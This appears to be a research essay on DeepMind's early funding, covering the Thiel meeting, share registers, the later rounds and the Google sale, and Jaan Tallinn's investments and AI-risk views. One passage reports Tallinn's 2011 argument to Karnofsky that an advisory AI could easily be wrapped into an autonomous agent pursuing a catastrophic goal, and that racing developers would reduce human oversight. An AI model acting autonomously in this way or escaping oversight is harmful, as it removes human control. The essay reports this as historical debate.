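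The programme slightly supports the account that places the encounter at Thiel's party. Thiel did not speak at the 2010 Summit, so a speaker hoping to meet him could not have counted on finding him at the Hyatt Regency, whereas he would certainly have been at his own party. But Business Insider does not connect the party with the Summit or even give its date. The connection rests on Mallaby, who reports the same remark and the same meeting the next day, and says that Hassabis had gone to San Francisco for the conference.

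Where the founders met Thiel matters for judging what the Summit contributed. Anyone with a ticket could approach him in a hotel corridor, but talking to him in his living room required an invitation from him or from someone he trusted. If the party version is right, a ticket alone would probably not have been enough, and Hassabis would have needed his place on the programme, Yudkowsky's help, or both. In that case, the people who ran the conference would have mattered more than the conference itself.

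It would also change the purpose of the lecture, since speakers might well have been invited to the party. In that case, a place on the program would have been enough to get Hassabis in, whether or not Thiel attended his lecture.

### The next day

Hassabis said in a 2017 talk, which Business Insider also quotes, that the first time he pitched to Thiel, Thiel "decided to invest within the first meeting". This is consistent with the story of two meetings if the conversation about chess contained no pitch. Thiel would then have decided the following day, when Hassabis first pitched to him.

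Thiel may have taken longer to decide than it sounds. In the same talk, Hassabis said that Thiel had never invested outside the United States at that time, perhaps not even outside the West Coast, and doubted that anyone could build a big technology company anywhere but Silicon Valley. Hassabis said the founders "eventually" convinced Thiel that there were good reasons to be in London, which suggests either a long meeting or several more conversations after it. Thiel could have decided on the first day that he wanted to invest, and negotiated the location, amount and terms later.

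The sources also disagree about who was there. Business Insider says Thiel agreed to meet all three founders. Mallaby mentioned only Hassabis, but he was telling Hassabis's story and had no particular reason to list the others. *Book Review* is harder to reconcile with Business Insider's account, because it says only Hassabis and Legg went to America to look for money. If Suleyman stayed in London, he cannot have been at Thiel's house the next day.

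Suleyman isn't on the Summit programme, but he could have attended without giving a lecture, and he would have had good reason to if the founders expected to meet an investor. The reviewer was compressing a long book into a few paragraphs and may have named only the two who spoke. Or possibly the Times, or Business Insider after it, listed DeepMind's founders and assumed that all of them were present. Suleyman's attendance is among the least certain details of the story, and it would be one of the easiest to check, because he would remember whether he flew to San Francisco.

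It is much safer to assume that Legg was present. He had lectured at the Summit, he was in the city, and he understood the technical side of the plan as well as Hassabis did. Of the founders, he could also best have answered questions from someone who had followed Yudkowsky's work for years.

With these reservations, the pieces make a plausible sequence. Legg's contacts helped get the two men onto the programme. Yudkowsky introduced them to Thiel, probably at or just before a party at Thiel's house, where Hassabis talked about chess. Hassabis came back the next day with Legg, and perhaps Suleyman, and asked for money.

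The dates of the party and the pitch are uncertain. Hassabis was due to speak on the Saturday. If the party was that evening, the pitch was on Sunday, while the Summit was still going on. If the party was on Sunday evening, the pitch was on Monday 16 August. The party could also have been before the lectures began, in which case Hassabis may have pitched to Thiel on the same day that he first showed the DeepMind logo to an audience.

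### Where the stories come from

Very few people can have heard the remark about chess. Hassabis and Thiel did, and Legg and Yudkowsky may have been standing nearby. All four could confirm or deny the introduction. More people knew about the pitch, including whichever founders attended and probably some of Thiel's colleagues, since he would have had to explain the investment to them.

Hassabis is almost certainly the main source for the chess story. The Times quoted him on it directly. Mallaby, who spoke with him for more than thirty hours according to the book's publisher, told the story from Hassabis's side, including his reason for not mentioning the company. The agreement between the two accounts shows that Hassabis has told the story consistently, but it adds little evidence that things happened that way.

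A third account, Cade Metz's *Genius Makers* (2021), a history of the people and companies behind modern AI, does not independently confirm the 2023 article. Metz, a technology correspondent at the Times, was one of the article's reporters, so any details of the meeting that appear in both would come from the same reporter, and quite possibly from the same interviews.

Mallaby's other stories give some idea of what kind of witness Hassabis is. Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that colleagues at the games studio called Hassabis "the Jedi" because he could look people in the eye and make them believe him. When a demonstration of the studio's big game crashed at an important trade show, Hassabis talked so well that he got the funding anyway. He also has an eye for details that make a story better, and likes to point out that DeepMind's first office was next to the pedestrian crossing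 where the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

In Mallaby's account, Hassabis's meetings with other rich men also center on one clever thing that Hassabis said. At dinner with Mark Zuckerberg, who wanted to buy DeepMind for Facebook, Hassabis brought up augmented reality and then 3-D printing. Zuckerberg was as enthusiastic about these as he had been about AI, and Hassabis concluded that his enthusiasm meant little. When Elon Musk told him that a colony on Mars would keep humanity safe, Hassabis replied that an AI could build a rocket and follow. Hassabis may really conduct important conversations this way, and a strong chess player might well plan his opening moves. But people also polish stories that they tell often, and they usually cut the dull parts first, such as someone else making the introduction.

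There is no good reason to think Hassabis invented the chess remark. It is the kind of thing he would say, Thiel could have publicly contradicted it, and it explains why Thiel gave a second meeting to a stranger from London. His claim that he prepared for a year is more doubtful. It makes the story better, nobody else could have checked it, and he may have counted months when he only hoped to meet Thiel.

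The reporting also introduces some errors. Business Insider describes Hassabis as a chess master who had won multiple world championships, but Mallaby says he ranked second in the world for his age. An article that exaggerates his chess record could also have omitted or changed details of the party. The reviewer's account of Mallaby's book is also second-hand, and it is the only version that spells out the chain from Legg to Yudkowsky to Thiel.

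The evidence for Yudkowsky's part has a different weakness. Three sources mention it, more than for most of the story, and Hagey was writing about Altman, so she had less reason than Mallaby to adopt Hassabis's perspective. But her article came out a year before Mallaby's book, so he could have taken the claim from her, and Alton gives no source for it. There may be two independent lines of evidence or only one.

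Mallaby was better able than the others to compare recollections. His sources included Suleyman, whom the publisher calls Hassabis's "estranged cofounder" and counts among Hassabis's detractors. If Suleyman went to Thiel's house, he could have corrected an account of the pitch that flattered Hassabis too much. He would have been less helpful about the chess conversation unless he was also at the party. Mallaby's previous book was a history of venture capital, so he probably also knew people on the investors' side.

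Legg would be the most useful witness, because he is the only person the accounts connect with every stage, from the Institute's circle to the meeting at the house. He could say whether Hassabis pursued the invitation for a year or heard about the Summit from Legg, and whether Yudkowsky did more than give their names. Thiel could settle where he first met the founders. But both would be recalling a weekend from sixteen years ago that has since become famous, and they have probably heard Hassabis's version many times. Emails from the summer of 2010, particularly any that Yudkowsky or Legg sent to Thiel before the conference, would be better evidence than either man's memory.

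## What Thiel invested and what the later rounds added

Founders Fund, Thiel's venture capital firm, paid about £1.41m in February 2011 for 39 per cent of DeepMind. These figures come from filings at Companies House, where British companies must report share issues and regularly list their shareholders. Journalists and biographers agree much more closely on the amount paid than on the size of the stake.

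### The first round

Hodson wrote that DeepMind raised £2m, £1.4m of it from Thiel. The New York Times gave a figure of about $2.25m, which Business Insider repeated. Huxiu's *DeepMind往事* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on a biography of Hassabis, says he traded nearly half the company for $2.3m. At the early 2011 exchange rate of about $1.60 to the pound, £1.4m was about $2.24m, so all three figures are evidently for the same payment.

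The stake is harder to reconcile. If £1.4m bought 49 per cent of the company, the other £600,000 would have bought 21 per cent at the same price, and the founders would have given up 70 per cent in their first round. Few founders would agree to that, and an investor might not want it either, because founders who own little of their company have less reason to stay. If the whole £2m bought nearly half, Thiel's share of the company was about a third.

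DeepMind's *Annual Return* (2011), which lists the shareholders as of 23 September that year, settles the question. DeepMind had 6,383,752 shares, and 2,996,998 of them were Series A preferred shares priced at £0.5714 each. (Holders of preferred shares usually get their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything if the company fails or sells for very little.) Three Founders Fund entities held 1,799,861, 639,259 and 32,878 Series A shares, or 2,471,998 together. That gives

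- Founders Fund's payment: 2,471,998 × £0.5714 = £1.41m
- Founders Fund's stake: 2,471,998 ÷ 6,383,752 = 38.7 per cent
- the stake of all Series A investors: 2,996,998 ÷ 6,383,752 = 46.9 per cent

Hodson's £1.4m is therefore right. Huxiu seems to have combined the share that all the Series A investors bought, "nearly half", with the $2.3m that Founders Fund alone paid.

The Series A shares on the register brought in only £1.71m, less than Hodson's £2m. The accounts that DeepMind filed for the period to 30 September 2011 explain most of the difference. They show a share premium, the amount investors have paid above the face value of their shares, of £1,986,176. About £274,000 of this cannot have come from Series A, so some people must have bought ordinary shares at well above face value. The number of ordinary shares rose from 2.8 million at the end of December 2010, when Companies House records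 put the total share capital at £280 in shares of a hundredth of a penny each, to 3,386,754 by the following September. If outsiders bought all the new ordinary shares, the December shareholders were left with 44 per cent of the company.

At £0.5714 a share, DeepMind was worth £3.65m, including about £2m in cash that investors had just paid in. The investors had valued the founders, their plan and any work already done at less than £2m.

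Companies House dates the share issue to 25 February 2011, more than six months after the Summit. Hassabis remembers Thiel deciding at the first meeting, and that may be true, but the founders then waited half a year for the money. They probably caused part of the delay themselves, since they did not have a company called DeepMind until 15 November 2010 and did not divide its shares into small units until 22 December. Thiel's doubts about London may also have contributed.

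The register also shows that the investor was Founders Fund, although most writers name Thiel. A venture capital firm mainly invests other people's money and owes them a return. Thiel could give to the Singularity Institute because he liked its aims, but the fund needed some prospect of a profit from DeepMind.

The fund's 39 per cent stake came with one board seat, which went to Luke Nosek. A DeepMind spokesperson told Pulse that the founders had "always held a board majority" (*Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders*). Counting directors, this is wrong for much of the period. Companies House records show that from February to December 2011 the board consisted of Hassabis, Nosek and David Gammon. Legg and Suleyman joined on 23 December, along with Tallinn, which gave the founders three seats out of five. When Bart Swanson, an American executive, joined in June 2013,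 they had three out of six. The spokesperson could still be right if Gammon represented the founders, or if the company's rules gave them extra votes.

### Why Founders Fund invested

Writers disagree about whether Thiel believed in AGI. Hodson claims that Thiel believes in it "with even greater fervour than Hassabis". The Huxiu article says that he didn't believe in it and probably invested because he liked "non-consensus" bets, such as his earlier investment in the rocket company SpaceX.

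The best evidence for Hodson's view is Thiel's 2009 Summit talk, in which he worried that the singularity would come too late. He gave the talk a year before he met Hassabis, so DeepMind's later success cannot have influenced it. Someone who thinks the economy will decline without new technology has an obvious reason to back a company trying to build AGI. But Thiel was speaking to an audience that had paid to hear about the singularity, and he could want the technology to arrive soon without expecting a particular London start-up to build it.

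The contrarian explanation does not require Thiel to have expected that. He could have thought that Hassabis would almost certainly fail and still have considered the shares cheap, because the price of a young company's shares depends on what other investors think of it, and in 2010 most of them thought little of AI. With DeepMind valued at £3.65m, an investor who kept the same percentage would break even on average if the company had one chance in a hundred of becoming worth £365m and was otherwise worthless. Dilution as heavy as DeepMind's turned out to be would raise the required chance to about one in forty.

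Mallaby gives Nosek's advocacy inside Founders Fund much of the credit for the deal. According to Shortform's summary of Mallaby's interview, Thiel encouraged partners to back companies they felt strongly about even when colleagues disagreed, and Nosek later flew to London for board meetings. Mallaby uses DeepMind to illustrate his view that the best returns come from improbable bets, so he may have made the story a little too neat. But Nosek, unlike Thiel, did join the board. Companies House records show that he became a director on 23 February 2011, two days before the share issue, and stayed until Google owned the company.

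Nosek's role is hard to reconcile with Hassabis's memory that Thiel decided in the first meeting. If Thiel had, Nosek would have had little left to argue for, since few colleagues would have tried to stop the firm's best-known partner. Perhaps Thiel liked Hassabis and said so, and Nosek then examined the company, agreed terms and defended the idea to sceptical partners. Or perhaps Thiel agreed mainly because Nosek was so keen. Either way, the founders needed a strong supporter inside the firm as well as an introduction to Thiel, yet none of the accounts of the Summit mentions Nosek.

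Thiel's interest in the singularity probably explains why he listened to a pitch about AGI. The low price and Nosek's enthusiasm seem enough on their own to explain why the fund invested £1.4m. Thiel's motive should also have affected what he did later. If he mainly wanted AGI to come sooner, he should have become keener as the field started to make progress, but if he mainly liked unpopular bets, he should have lost interest once other investors arrived.

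### The second round and Thiel's refusal

DeepMind issued shares several times between 28 December 2011 and 12 March 2012. DeepMind's *Annual Return* (2012) lists 10,582,346 shares in total, about 4.2 million more than a year earlier, and a price of £3.5237 for the new class of preferred shares, six times the first-round price. If every new share sold for that much, the round raised £14.8m. In DeepMind's accounts for the period to the end of 2012, the share premium rose by nearly as much, £14.7m, to £16,715,682. Tallinn's investment fund was among the buyers.

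Pulse reports that Founders Fund held 4,490,487 shares on the register at the time of the sale to Google, so it must have bought about two million more after the first round. Its number of Series A shares had not changed by September 2012, and it probably bought the others in this second round. At £3.5237 each, they would have cost £7.1m, five times what the fund paid in 2011 and nearly half of what DeepMind raised in the round. Founders Fund would then have owned 42 per cent of the company, slightly more than it started with.

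But by late 2012, Thiel would not invest any more. Mallaby's biography reportedly says this was because DeepMind had become too expensive and AI too mainstream. Huxiu also says he hesitated just as AI became popular, which greatly disappointed Hassabis.

AI still had few investors in 2012, but they saw the field change suddenly that year. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist in Toronto, and two of his students used a neural network to win ImageNet, a contest in recognising the contents of photographs. They then formed a company with almost no assets except themselves and auctioned it. According to Huxiu, Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind bid, and Google won with $44m. That price was more than seven times what investors had valued DeepMind at in early 2011.

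DeepMind had bid $10m for three people, which was a lot for a small company but less than half of its cash. It had raised £16.7m (about $27m) and reported £13.7m (about $22m) in cash at the end of 2012. The Huxiu article exaggerates the gamble by describing the bid as nearly everything DeepMind had, on the grounds that it had raised only $12m in total.

Thiel's refusal fits an investor who likes unpopular bets, but it is harder to reconcile with Hodson's picture of a man who believed in AGI more fervently than Hassabis. DeepMind was worth £37m at the second-round price, and someone who expected it to build AGI would hardly have minded paying two or three times as much. However, if Founders Fund had already invested £8.5m and owned two-fifths of DeepMind, Thiel had good reason not to risk more of his investors' money on one company, whatever he thought about AGI.

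### Musk and Horizons Ventures

Elon Musk had known Thiel since their time at PayPal. Huxiu reports that Hassabis met Musk through Thiel, described DeepMind to him as a kind of Manhattan Project, and got $5m. According to Pulse, the Elon Musk Revocable Trust had 505,051 shares at the time of the sale. An investment of $5m would put the price at $9.90 a share, to within a hundredth of a cent. A random number of shares would very rarely give such a round price, so the reported $5m is almost certainly right.

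Musk probably bought his shares in 2013, because the price of $9.90, about £6.20 at $1.60 to the pound, was far more than investors paid in the second round. Companies House records show share issues on 28 March, 16 April, 14 June and 2 December of that year. Any of the first three dates seems possible, but the last was only weeks before the sale.

The biggest new investor in 2013 was Horizons Ventures, which invests for the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing. Huxiu says that DeepMind raised $25m in its Series C, including $13.6m from Solina Chau, who represented Li. DeepMind's *Unaudited Abbreviated Accounts* (2014) show a larger total, with the share premium rising by £24.7m during 2013 to £41,399,286. The $25m may be a mistake for £25m. If not, DeepMind must have raised about another $14m that year outside the round, which could include Musk's $5m.

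Either way, DeepMind could manage without more of Thiel's money. It raised more in 2013 than in all the previous years together, and Thiel had still helped indirectly by introducing Musk. If Founders Fund did buy its extra shares in the second round, the fund and Musk together supplied about £11.6m, or 28 per cent, of the £41.4m that DeepMind raised before the end of 2013. In the first round, Founders Fund alone supplied 71 per cent. So the money that DeepMind got through the meeting with Thiel mattered most at the beginning, when the sums were small.

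### The sale to Google

DeepMind had £31,986,975 in cash at the end of 2013, according to its accounts, so it was not running out of money when it sold. It had raised £24.7m that year and its cash had grown by about £18m, which means it had used about £6.4m. At that rate, its cash would have lasted five years. But its costs were about to rise steeply. In 2015, under Google, it lost £54.3m, of which Pulse attributes £44.3m to payroll and related costs. At that rate of loss, the cash it had before the sale would have lasted seven months.

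Hassabis would have had to keep raising much larger sums to grow at anything like this speed, and Huxiu describes him as fed up with repeatedly having to prove the company's worth to investors. Larry Page, Google's co-founder, made an argument that suited this frustration. In Huxiu's account, Page had heard about Hassabis from Hinton, first met him at Musk's birthday party and asked him to go for a walk. He asked why Hassabis did not use the resources Google already had, if his aim was to build AGI and not a company.

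Thiel's introduction to Musk may therefore have led to the sale as well as the $5m investment. But Page already knew of Hassabis through Hinton and could have met him another way. The trade news site MrWeb cites a Forbes report that Google tried and failed to buy DeepMind in 2012, so Google may have wanted the company for some time.

Musk did not want Google to own AGI and, according to Huxiu, proposed that Tesla or SpaceX buy DeepMind instead. Facebook also bid and lost, Efrati (2014) reported in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board*. According to Pulse, both Google and Facebook had wanted DeepMind to move to Silicon Valley, as Thiel had in 2010. It again stayed in London, and the agreement with Google also included safety terms. On 24 January 2014, Nosek, Tallinn, Swanson and the three founders left the board, and Google's directors replaced them.

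Google confirmed the purchase but would not give the price, and the reported figures vary a good deal.

| Source | Price |
|---|---|
| MrWeb | $400m to $500m |
| Business Insider | More than $500m |
| Hodson; Pulse | $600m |
| Huxiu; Shortform | $650m |

Within days of the sale, The Information, the technology news site that published Efrati's report, also put the price at more than half a billion dollars. Mallaby, who probably had the best access to people who knew the true figure, gives $650m, which Shortform repeats. Some of the disagreement may arise because not every reporter counted payments that depended on people staying. Hodson mentions that in 2019 the founders and early employees were still waiting until they could leave with their money from the deal.

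### What the investors made

Hodson wrote that Thiel and other early investors earned a 5,000 per cent return, a gain of 50 times the original sum. On $2.25m, that is $112.5m. With the original money added, the shares would have been worth about $115m, or 19 per cent of a $600m sale. Founders Fund started with 38.7 per cent, so DeepMind would have had to roughly double its number of shares for the fund's first-round stake to shrink that much.

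DeepMind's *Annual Return* (2014) gives a final total of 16,406,358 shares, more than two and a half times as many as after the first round. Some of the increase came very late. Companies House lists the last share issue on 24 January 2014, the day the board changed. Employees may have been using options, which are rights to buy shares at a price fixed earlier.

| Date | Total shares | Founders Fund's first-round shares | Price per share |
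|---|---|---|---|
| February 2011 | 6,383,752 | 38.7% | £0.57 |
| March 2012 | 10,582,346 | 23.4% | £3.52 |
| January 2014 | 16,406,358 | 15.1% | About £23, if Google paid $600m |

The fund's first-round shares were therefore worth about $90m at the sale, 40 times what it paid, a return of 3,900 per cent. A 5,000 per cent return would have required a price of about $760m, and no one has reported one that high. At $400m, the lowest reported price, the shares were worth 27 times what the fund paid. Hodson's number is too high, although he is right that the investment was spectacular.

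Founders Fund made more in total because of the shares it bought later. Pulse calculates that the fund's 4,490,487 shares, 27 per cent of the company, were worth $164m at a price of $600m. Hassabis had 3,435,605 shares, Suleyman 867,672 and Legg 736,406. Together they owned 31 per cent, so Pulse's claim that the fund owned more shares than all three founders is true only of each founder separately.

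If the fund bought its later shares at the second-round price, it spent about $13.6m on DeepMind in total and got back 12 times that amount. The second purchase would have returned six or seven times its cost. The $5m Musk invested in 2013 became about $18m, probably within a year, and Thiel could have expected a similar return on any money he invested on the same terms.

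## How Jaan Tallinn came to invest

Jaan Tallinn put much less money into DeepMind than Thiel's fund did. In his 2025 online comment, he explained that he had missed the Series A round, although encyclopedia entries have called him a Series A investor. His investment fund joined the two later rounds, Series B and Series C, and finished with roughly 1 per cent of the shares.

One per cent of DeepMind's final 16.4 million shares is about 164,000, which would have cost about £580,000 at the second-round price or £1m at the price Musk paid in 2013. The fund therefore probably supplied no more than 2 or 3 per cent of the £41.4m that DeepMind raised, and DeepMind could have managed without it. If Google paid $600m, the fund's shares were worth about $6m at the sale. Tallinn bought shares in DeepMind even though he believed that AGI, which the company was trying to build, might kill everyone.

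### From Skype to Yudkowsky

Tallinn grew up in Soviet Estonia, studied physics and spent about ten years writing computer games before helping to build the file-sharing program Kazaa and then Skype. In 2015 he told the website Edge that he had sold his Skype shares when eBay bought the company in September 2005. (Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023) dates the sale to 2009, when eBay sold most of Skype to other investors.) He kept working at Skype until 2009, when its founders and new owners fought a lawsuit over a technology licence. Tallinn ended up on the opposite side from Skype, which kept him from his usual work for about half a year, and he looked for something else important to do. He then read Yudkowsky, who argued that AI would not turn out well unless people worked to make it so.

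Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?* starts the story two years earlier. In this version, Tallinn came across Yudkowsky's essay "Staring into the Singularity" in 2007 and found that Yudkowsky had written more than a thousand other articles and posts. He wrote a program to collect them, sort them by date and format them for his iPhone, then spent most of a year reading them. Afterwards he emailed Yudkowsky, introduced himself as one of Skype's founding engineers and offered to help. Soon after that, he flew to California for other meetings, and the two talked for four hours at a Panera Bread café in Millbrae, south of San Francisco. Tallinn then gave the Singularity Institute $5,000.

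Both accounts put the meeting in about 2009, since the magazine's reporter met Tallinn in 2018 and counted back nine years. They differ on when he began reading the essays. If he spent most of a year on them and met their author in 2009, he is unlikely to have started during a lawsuit that same year. Perhaps he found the essay in 2007 and read the rest seriously only when Skype left him more free time. The date on his email to Yudkowsky could settle this. The difference doesn't matter for DeepMind's history, because even the later date is a year before the company existed.

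Tallinn has since said that the idea of machines improving themselves persuaded him most. He checks an argument roughly as he would code, by looking for a bug, and if he cannot find one he gives the argument some probability of being right. The test is modest, since a programmer can miss a bug. But it explains why he took the Institute's staff seriously even though they had few academic credentials, which was one of Karnofsky's main complaints about them.

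Tallinn gave the Institute more as his interest grew. By 2018 he had given more than $600,000, according to Popular Science, and by April 2026 MIRI credited him with over $1.6m, including matching donations his own had attracted.

### His talks at the Summit

Tallinn first spoke at the Singularity Summit in New York in October 2011, giving a talk called "Balancing the Trichotomy: Individual vs. Society vs. Universe". He was not on the programme in 2010, when Hassabis and Legg spoke, though at least one acquaintance has remembered his first talk as being that year. In June 2011 he wrote to Karnofsky that he expected to present at the Summit in New York that October, and when he spoke again in 2012, the moderator welcomed him "back". He could have been in the audience in 2010, but nothing suggests that he was.

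*Why Now?* (Tallinn, 2012), the transcript of the later talk, shows how he presented the subject to people who already knew it. He told a cartoon story about Fred, a programmer whose employer is developing the next generation of computers. Fred hears a professor on television explain that a computer able to design other computers would set off an "intelligence explosion". Some outcomes would be wonderful and others would kill everyone, and programmers would decide which. Fred had never considered that his work might have such consequences.

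Most of the talk was about a different puzzle, which was why he should find himself alive just before the singularity. Tallinn repeated a story about a lottery, in which someone who wins at odds of one in ten should be glad, but someone who wins at odds of one in 10^60 should suspect that they have misunderstood the rules. He thought that being alive at this time looked like a win at the longer odds, because the period after the singularity should last at least a trillion trillion times as long as everything before it. His explanation relied on Bostrom's simulation argument. If later machines run many detailed simulations of the twenty-first century, most of the people who experience it are in a simulation, and it would not be strange to find oneself living in that period. With 999 simulations and one original, a person living through it would have one chance in a thousand of being in the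 original. He admitted that the counting becomes doubtful if the universe is infinite.

The danger of AI was therefore a premise of the talk, not its subject. By then Tallinn had been a director of DeepMind for most of a year, so he was partly responsible for a firm of programmers much like Fred's. The moderator introduced him as a founder of Skype, a partner in an investment firm and a major supporter of the Singularity Institute, but did not mention DeepMind.

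### What he believed in 2011

The best record of Tallinn's views before he joined DeepMind comes from a spring 2011 meeting of Humanity+ UK, a group interested in using technology to improve people. He showed slides that compared AI to an express train. *Future technology* (2011), a blog post about the event, calls the slides "profound" and explains the comparison: people expect to merge gradually with their machines, but nobody can hitch a lift on a train coming at several hundred kilometres an hour.

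In May 2011, Karnofsky telephoned Tallinn to ask whether the Institute deserved donations. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) later published the call and six weeks of emails as *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*. Tallinn put the probability "of us dying from an AGI disaster in double digits" and gave AGI at least a 10 per cent chance of arriving within twenty years. He compared himself to someone with a terminal disease, who wants a cure and does not ask whether the research will have useful by-products.

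Karnofsky doubted that AGI would be dangerous in the way the Institute expected. He imagined a system like Google Maps, which suggests a route but does not drive the car. It would predict the results of different actions and report the best one, and people would decide what to do. Tallinn replied that a trivial extra program could make such a system act on its own. The program would query the system for the best next step towards a goal, carry out that step and repeat the process. If the goal were to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere and the steps were messages sent over the internet, the result could be a disaster. He also thought that the owners of rival systems would be under "enormous strategic pressure" to make their systems more powerful, for example by cutting the time the systems spent waiting for people.

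Towards the end Tallinn tried to reduce the disagreement to probabilities. He argued that to dismiss the Institute's work, Karnofsky had to be 99 per cent sure that the first AGI would be an adviser of this kind, that it would have no harmful side effects, and that nobody would use it to build a more dangerous AGI. Each condition would then have to be about 99.7 per cent likely given the others. Tallinn put the probability of all three at less than 10 per cent simply because there were "too many ANDs", and probably less than 1 per cent after considering other evidence. Three independent conditions that are each slightly less likely than not do have a combined probability of about 10 per cent. But these conditions might tend to occur together, which would weaken the calculation, since people careful enough to build an adviser without side effects would probably also be careful about how they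 used it.

Karnofsky did not think the summary exactly matched his position. He thought it more likely that specialised AI tools would make the Institute's research obsolete before anyone built an AGI, or that this way of thinking about the problem would turn out to be wrong. Neither man persuaded the other, and Tallinn's figures were only personal estimates. But they make clear that he was already frightened of AGI, and they show why he cared about who built it. He supported the Institute partly because he thought its work would make it more likely that "safety-aware developers" built AGI first.

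Tallinn was already thinking about companies too. He told Karnofsky that he would look to "neuroscientists and AGI startups" for discoveries that might make the Institute's work unnecessary, and that the world needed many more safety-conscious research groups, commercial or not. He knew of two to five such groups, depending on how one counted, but did not name them. DeepMind, a start-up led by a neuroscientist and an AGI theorist with ties to the Institute, fits the description so well that he may have had it in mind.

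### Whether the fear or the investment came first

Kahn (2020), in the Fortune article *He’s worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, gives the opposite order. He writes that Tallinn's experience as an early investor in DeepMind "first ignited his concerns" about superhuman AI.

By May 2011 DeepMind had held only one funding round, and Tallinn had not taken part in it. He therefore owned no DeepMind shares when he told Karnofsky that AGI had a double-digit chance of killing everyone. He had already been giving money to the Institute for some time, and he said in the same conversation that, for him at least, it was the first group to point out the problem. He said all this before he invested, so he cannot have adjusted it later to make the investment look better.

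Kahn says in the same sentence that the experience had the same effect on Musk, so he may have attributed part of Musk's story to Tallinn. Seeing DeepMind from the inside could still have made Tallinn more worried, but in 2015 he told Edge that he had become "much more calm", perhaps because he had spent longer around AI companies and knew that the people in them meant well.

The order matters because it determines whether Tallinn's concern led to his investment or the other way round. On the actual dates, Yudkowsky's writings frightened him first, and the fear was part of what drew him to an AGI company. The Institute can therefore claim some credit, or blame, for the investment, although the money was not its own. If Kahn were right, Tallinn would have been an ordinary technology investor who bought shares in a promising company, learnt what it was doing and took fright, and the Institute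 would have had little to do with his investment or his fear.

It also affects how much his fear counts as evidence about DeepMind. Tallinn had formed his opinion about AGI before he came to the company, so his fear is weaker evidence that its research was dangerous than if he had had no opinion and become alarmed after reading it.

### How he got there and what he did on the board

Nobody has clearly identified who introduced Tallinn to DeepMind. He does not name anyone in his conversations with Karnofsky or Edge, and neither Popular Science nor Kahn does. Yudkowsky and Legg are the obvious candidates, because Tallinn had known Yudkowsky since about 2009 and Legg had been close to the Institute for even longer. Someone at Founders Fund could also have made the introduction, since Thiel supported the Institute too. Tallinn may not have needed an introduction. By 2011 he was talking to AI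 developers and could repeat a remark that a Google developer had made at a conference in Oxford.

Companies House lists Tallinn as a director of DeepMind from 23 December 2011, five days before the company began issuing shares in the second round. His fund must have agreed to invest by about then, probably after some weeks of negotiation. He therefore made contact with the founders before that December, most likely in 2011, after the Summit at which they met Thiel.

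SCAI's *Jaan Tallinn*, a profile on a Singapore government website, calls him a former "investor director", which usually means a director that investors have the right to choose. This is surprising for someone with so few shares. Even if his fund bought all its shares in the second round, it never owned more than about 1.6 per cent of the company, and Founders Fund, with around 40 per cent, also had one seat. Tallinn may have represented the smaller investors as a group, or the founders may have wanted him for his experience, since he had helped write two of the most widely used programs of the previous decade. Either way, the founders accepted a director who had said publicly that their kind of work could be disastrous.

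Tallinn stayed on the board for 25 months, until the sale to Google. Little is known about what he did as a director, because Companies House records who sat on a board but not what they said, and he has talked more about why he invested than about board meetings. He had little formal power, since he had only one vote. British law also requires directors to promote the success of their company for the benefit of its shareholders, so he was not free to treat DeepMind simply as a safety project.

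He was more visible outside the company. In 2012 he co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees, initially giving it close to $200,000. Existential risks are threats to humanity's survival, and the centre studies climate change, nuclear war and engineered diseases as well as AI. He told Popular Science that the other risks were "gateway drugs", because people would come over a danger they already believed in and then start to worry about AI. He thought his main contribution was his reputation, because academics who had ignored the argument about AI risk for years might listen to a successful engineer, as Price later said he had.

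There is no public evidence that Tallinn had a similar effect on DeepMind's founders, and Legg, at least, already took the subject seriously.

### Money that cares

Tallinn has given two reasons for investing in companies whose aims worry him. He told Semafor, "I want to displace money that doesn’t care", meaning that he would hold shares that indifferent investors would otherwise own. His second reason is access. *Pausing the AI Revolution?*, the description of a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview, says that he wanted "a seat at the table" at organisations that might take too much risk, and also wanted to support the teams most likely to make AI safe.

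Tallinn made these statements long after he bought his DeepMind shares, when people had begun asking him to justify the investment. The closest evidence from the time is his remark to Karnofsky about needing more safety-conscious groups. He could also have invested simply because he expected a profit, which he did make. But a purely financial investor would have had no reason to spend 2011 arguing publicly, without pay, that the product might kill the people who made it.

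The usual objection is that a company with more money builds AGI sooner, even if its investors worry about that. Whether this applies to a particular purchase depends on whether someone else would have bought the shares. Suppose DeepMind wants to sell £1m of shares. If Tallinn buys them in place of another willing buyer, the company raises the same £1m and works no faster, and he displaces an investor who did not share that worry. If there is no other buyer, he displaces nobody and gives DeepMind £1m it would otherwise have lacked.

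This is hard to combine with his other reason. Founders who have plenty of buyers can ignore any one of them, so an investor has the most influence when the company cannot easily replace his money, which is also when his money does the most to speed the company up. He can avoid this problem only if the founders want him for something besides his money. DeepMind's founders apparently did, since 1 per cent of the shares would not normally have brought him a board seat. By 2013 DeepMind was also raising so much that it could surely have found another buyer for his few hundred thousand pounds' worth of shares, so his investment probably did very little to hasten AGI. How much it improved safety is harder to say, because that depends on what happened in the boardroom.

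Tallinn's own emails suggest another version of the objection. He told Karnofsky that rival AGI projects would put each other under pressure to move fast. If so, funding one more project adds to the pressure on all of them, and this could be true even if the new project is more careful than the rest. Displacing other investors answers this objection only if the project would have found the money anyway.

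### Anthropic

The objection is stronger for Anthropic, an AI company whose founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought it gave safety too little attention. Tallinn led Anthropic's $124m Series A round in 2021. A lead investor agrees the price and terms with the company, and others then join on the same terms, so he mattered far more to this round than to any of DeepMind's.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had been on the telephone call with Karnofsky ten years earlier, and was one of the doubters then. When Tallinn compared AI safety to defusing a bomb, Amodei answered that there might be no bomb, or one so different from what they imagined that trying to defuse it would set it off. By 2021 he was running a company founded on the belief that the danger was real. Tallinn knew more about how Amodei thought than investors usually know about a founder, and he had reason to believe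 that Amodei's concern was sincere.

Even so, Tallinn doubted whether he had done the right thing. In 2023 he said that it was great to have a company focused on safety but that "this is proliferation". He thought Anthropic took safety more seriously than its competitors, but he was not sure that it or anyone else should be handling something dangerous.

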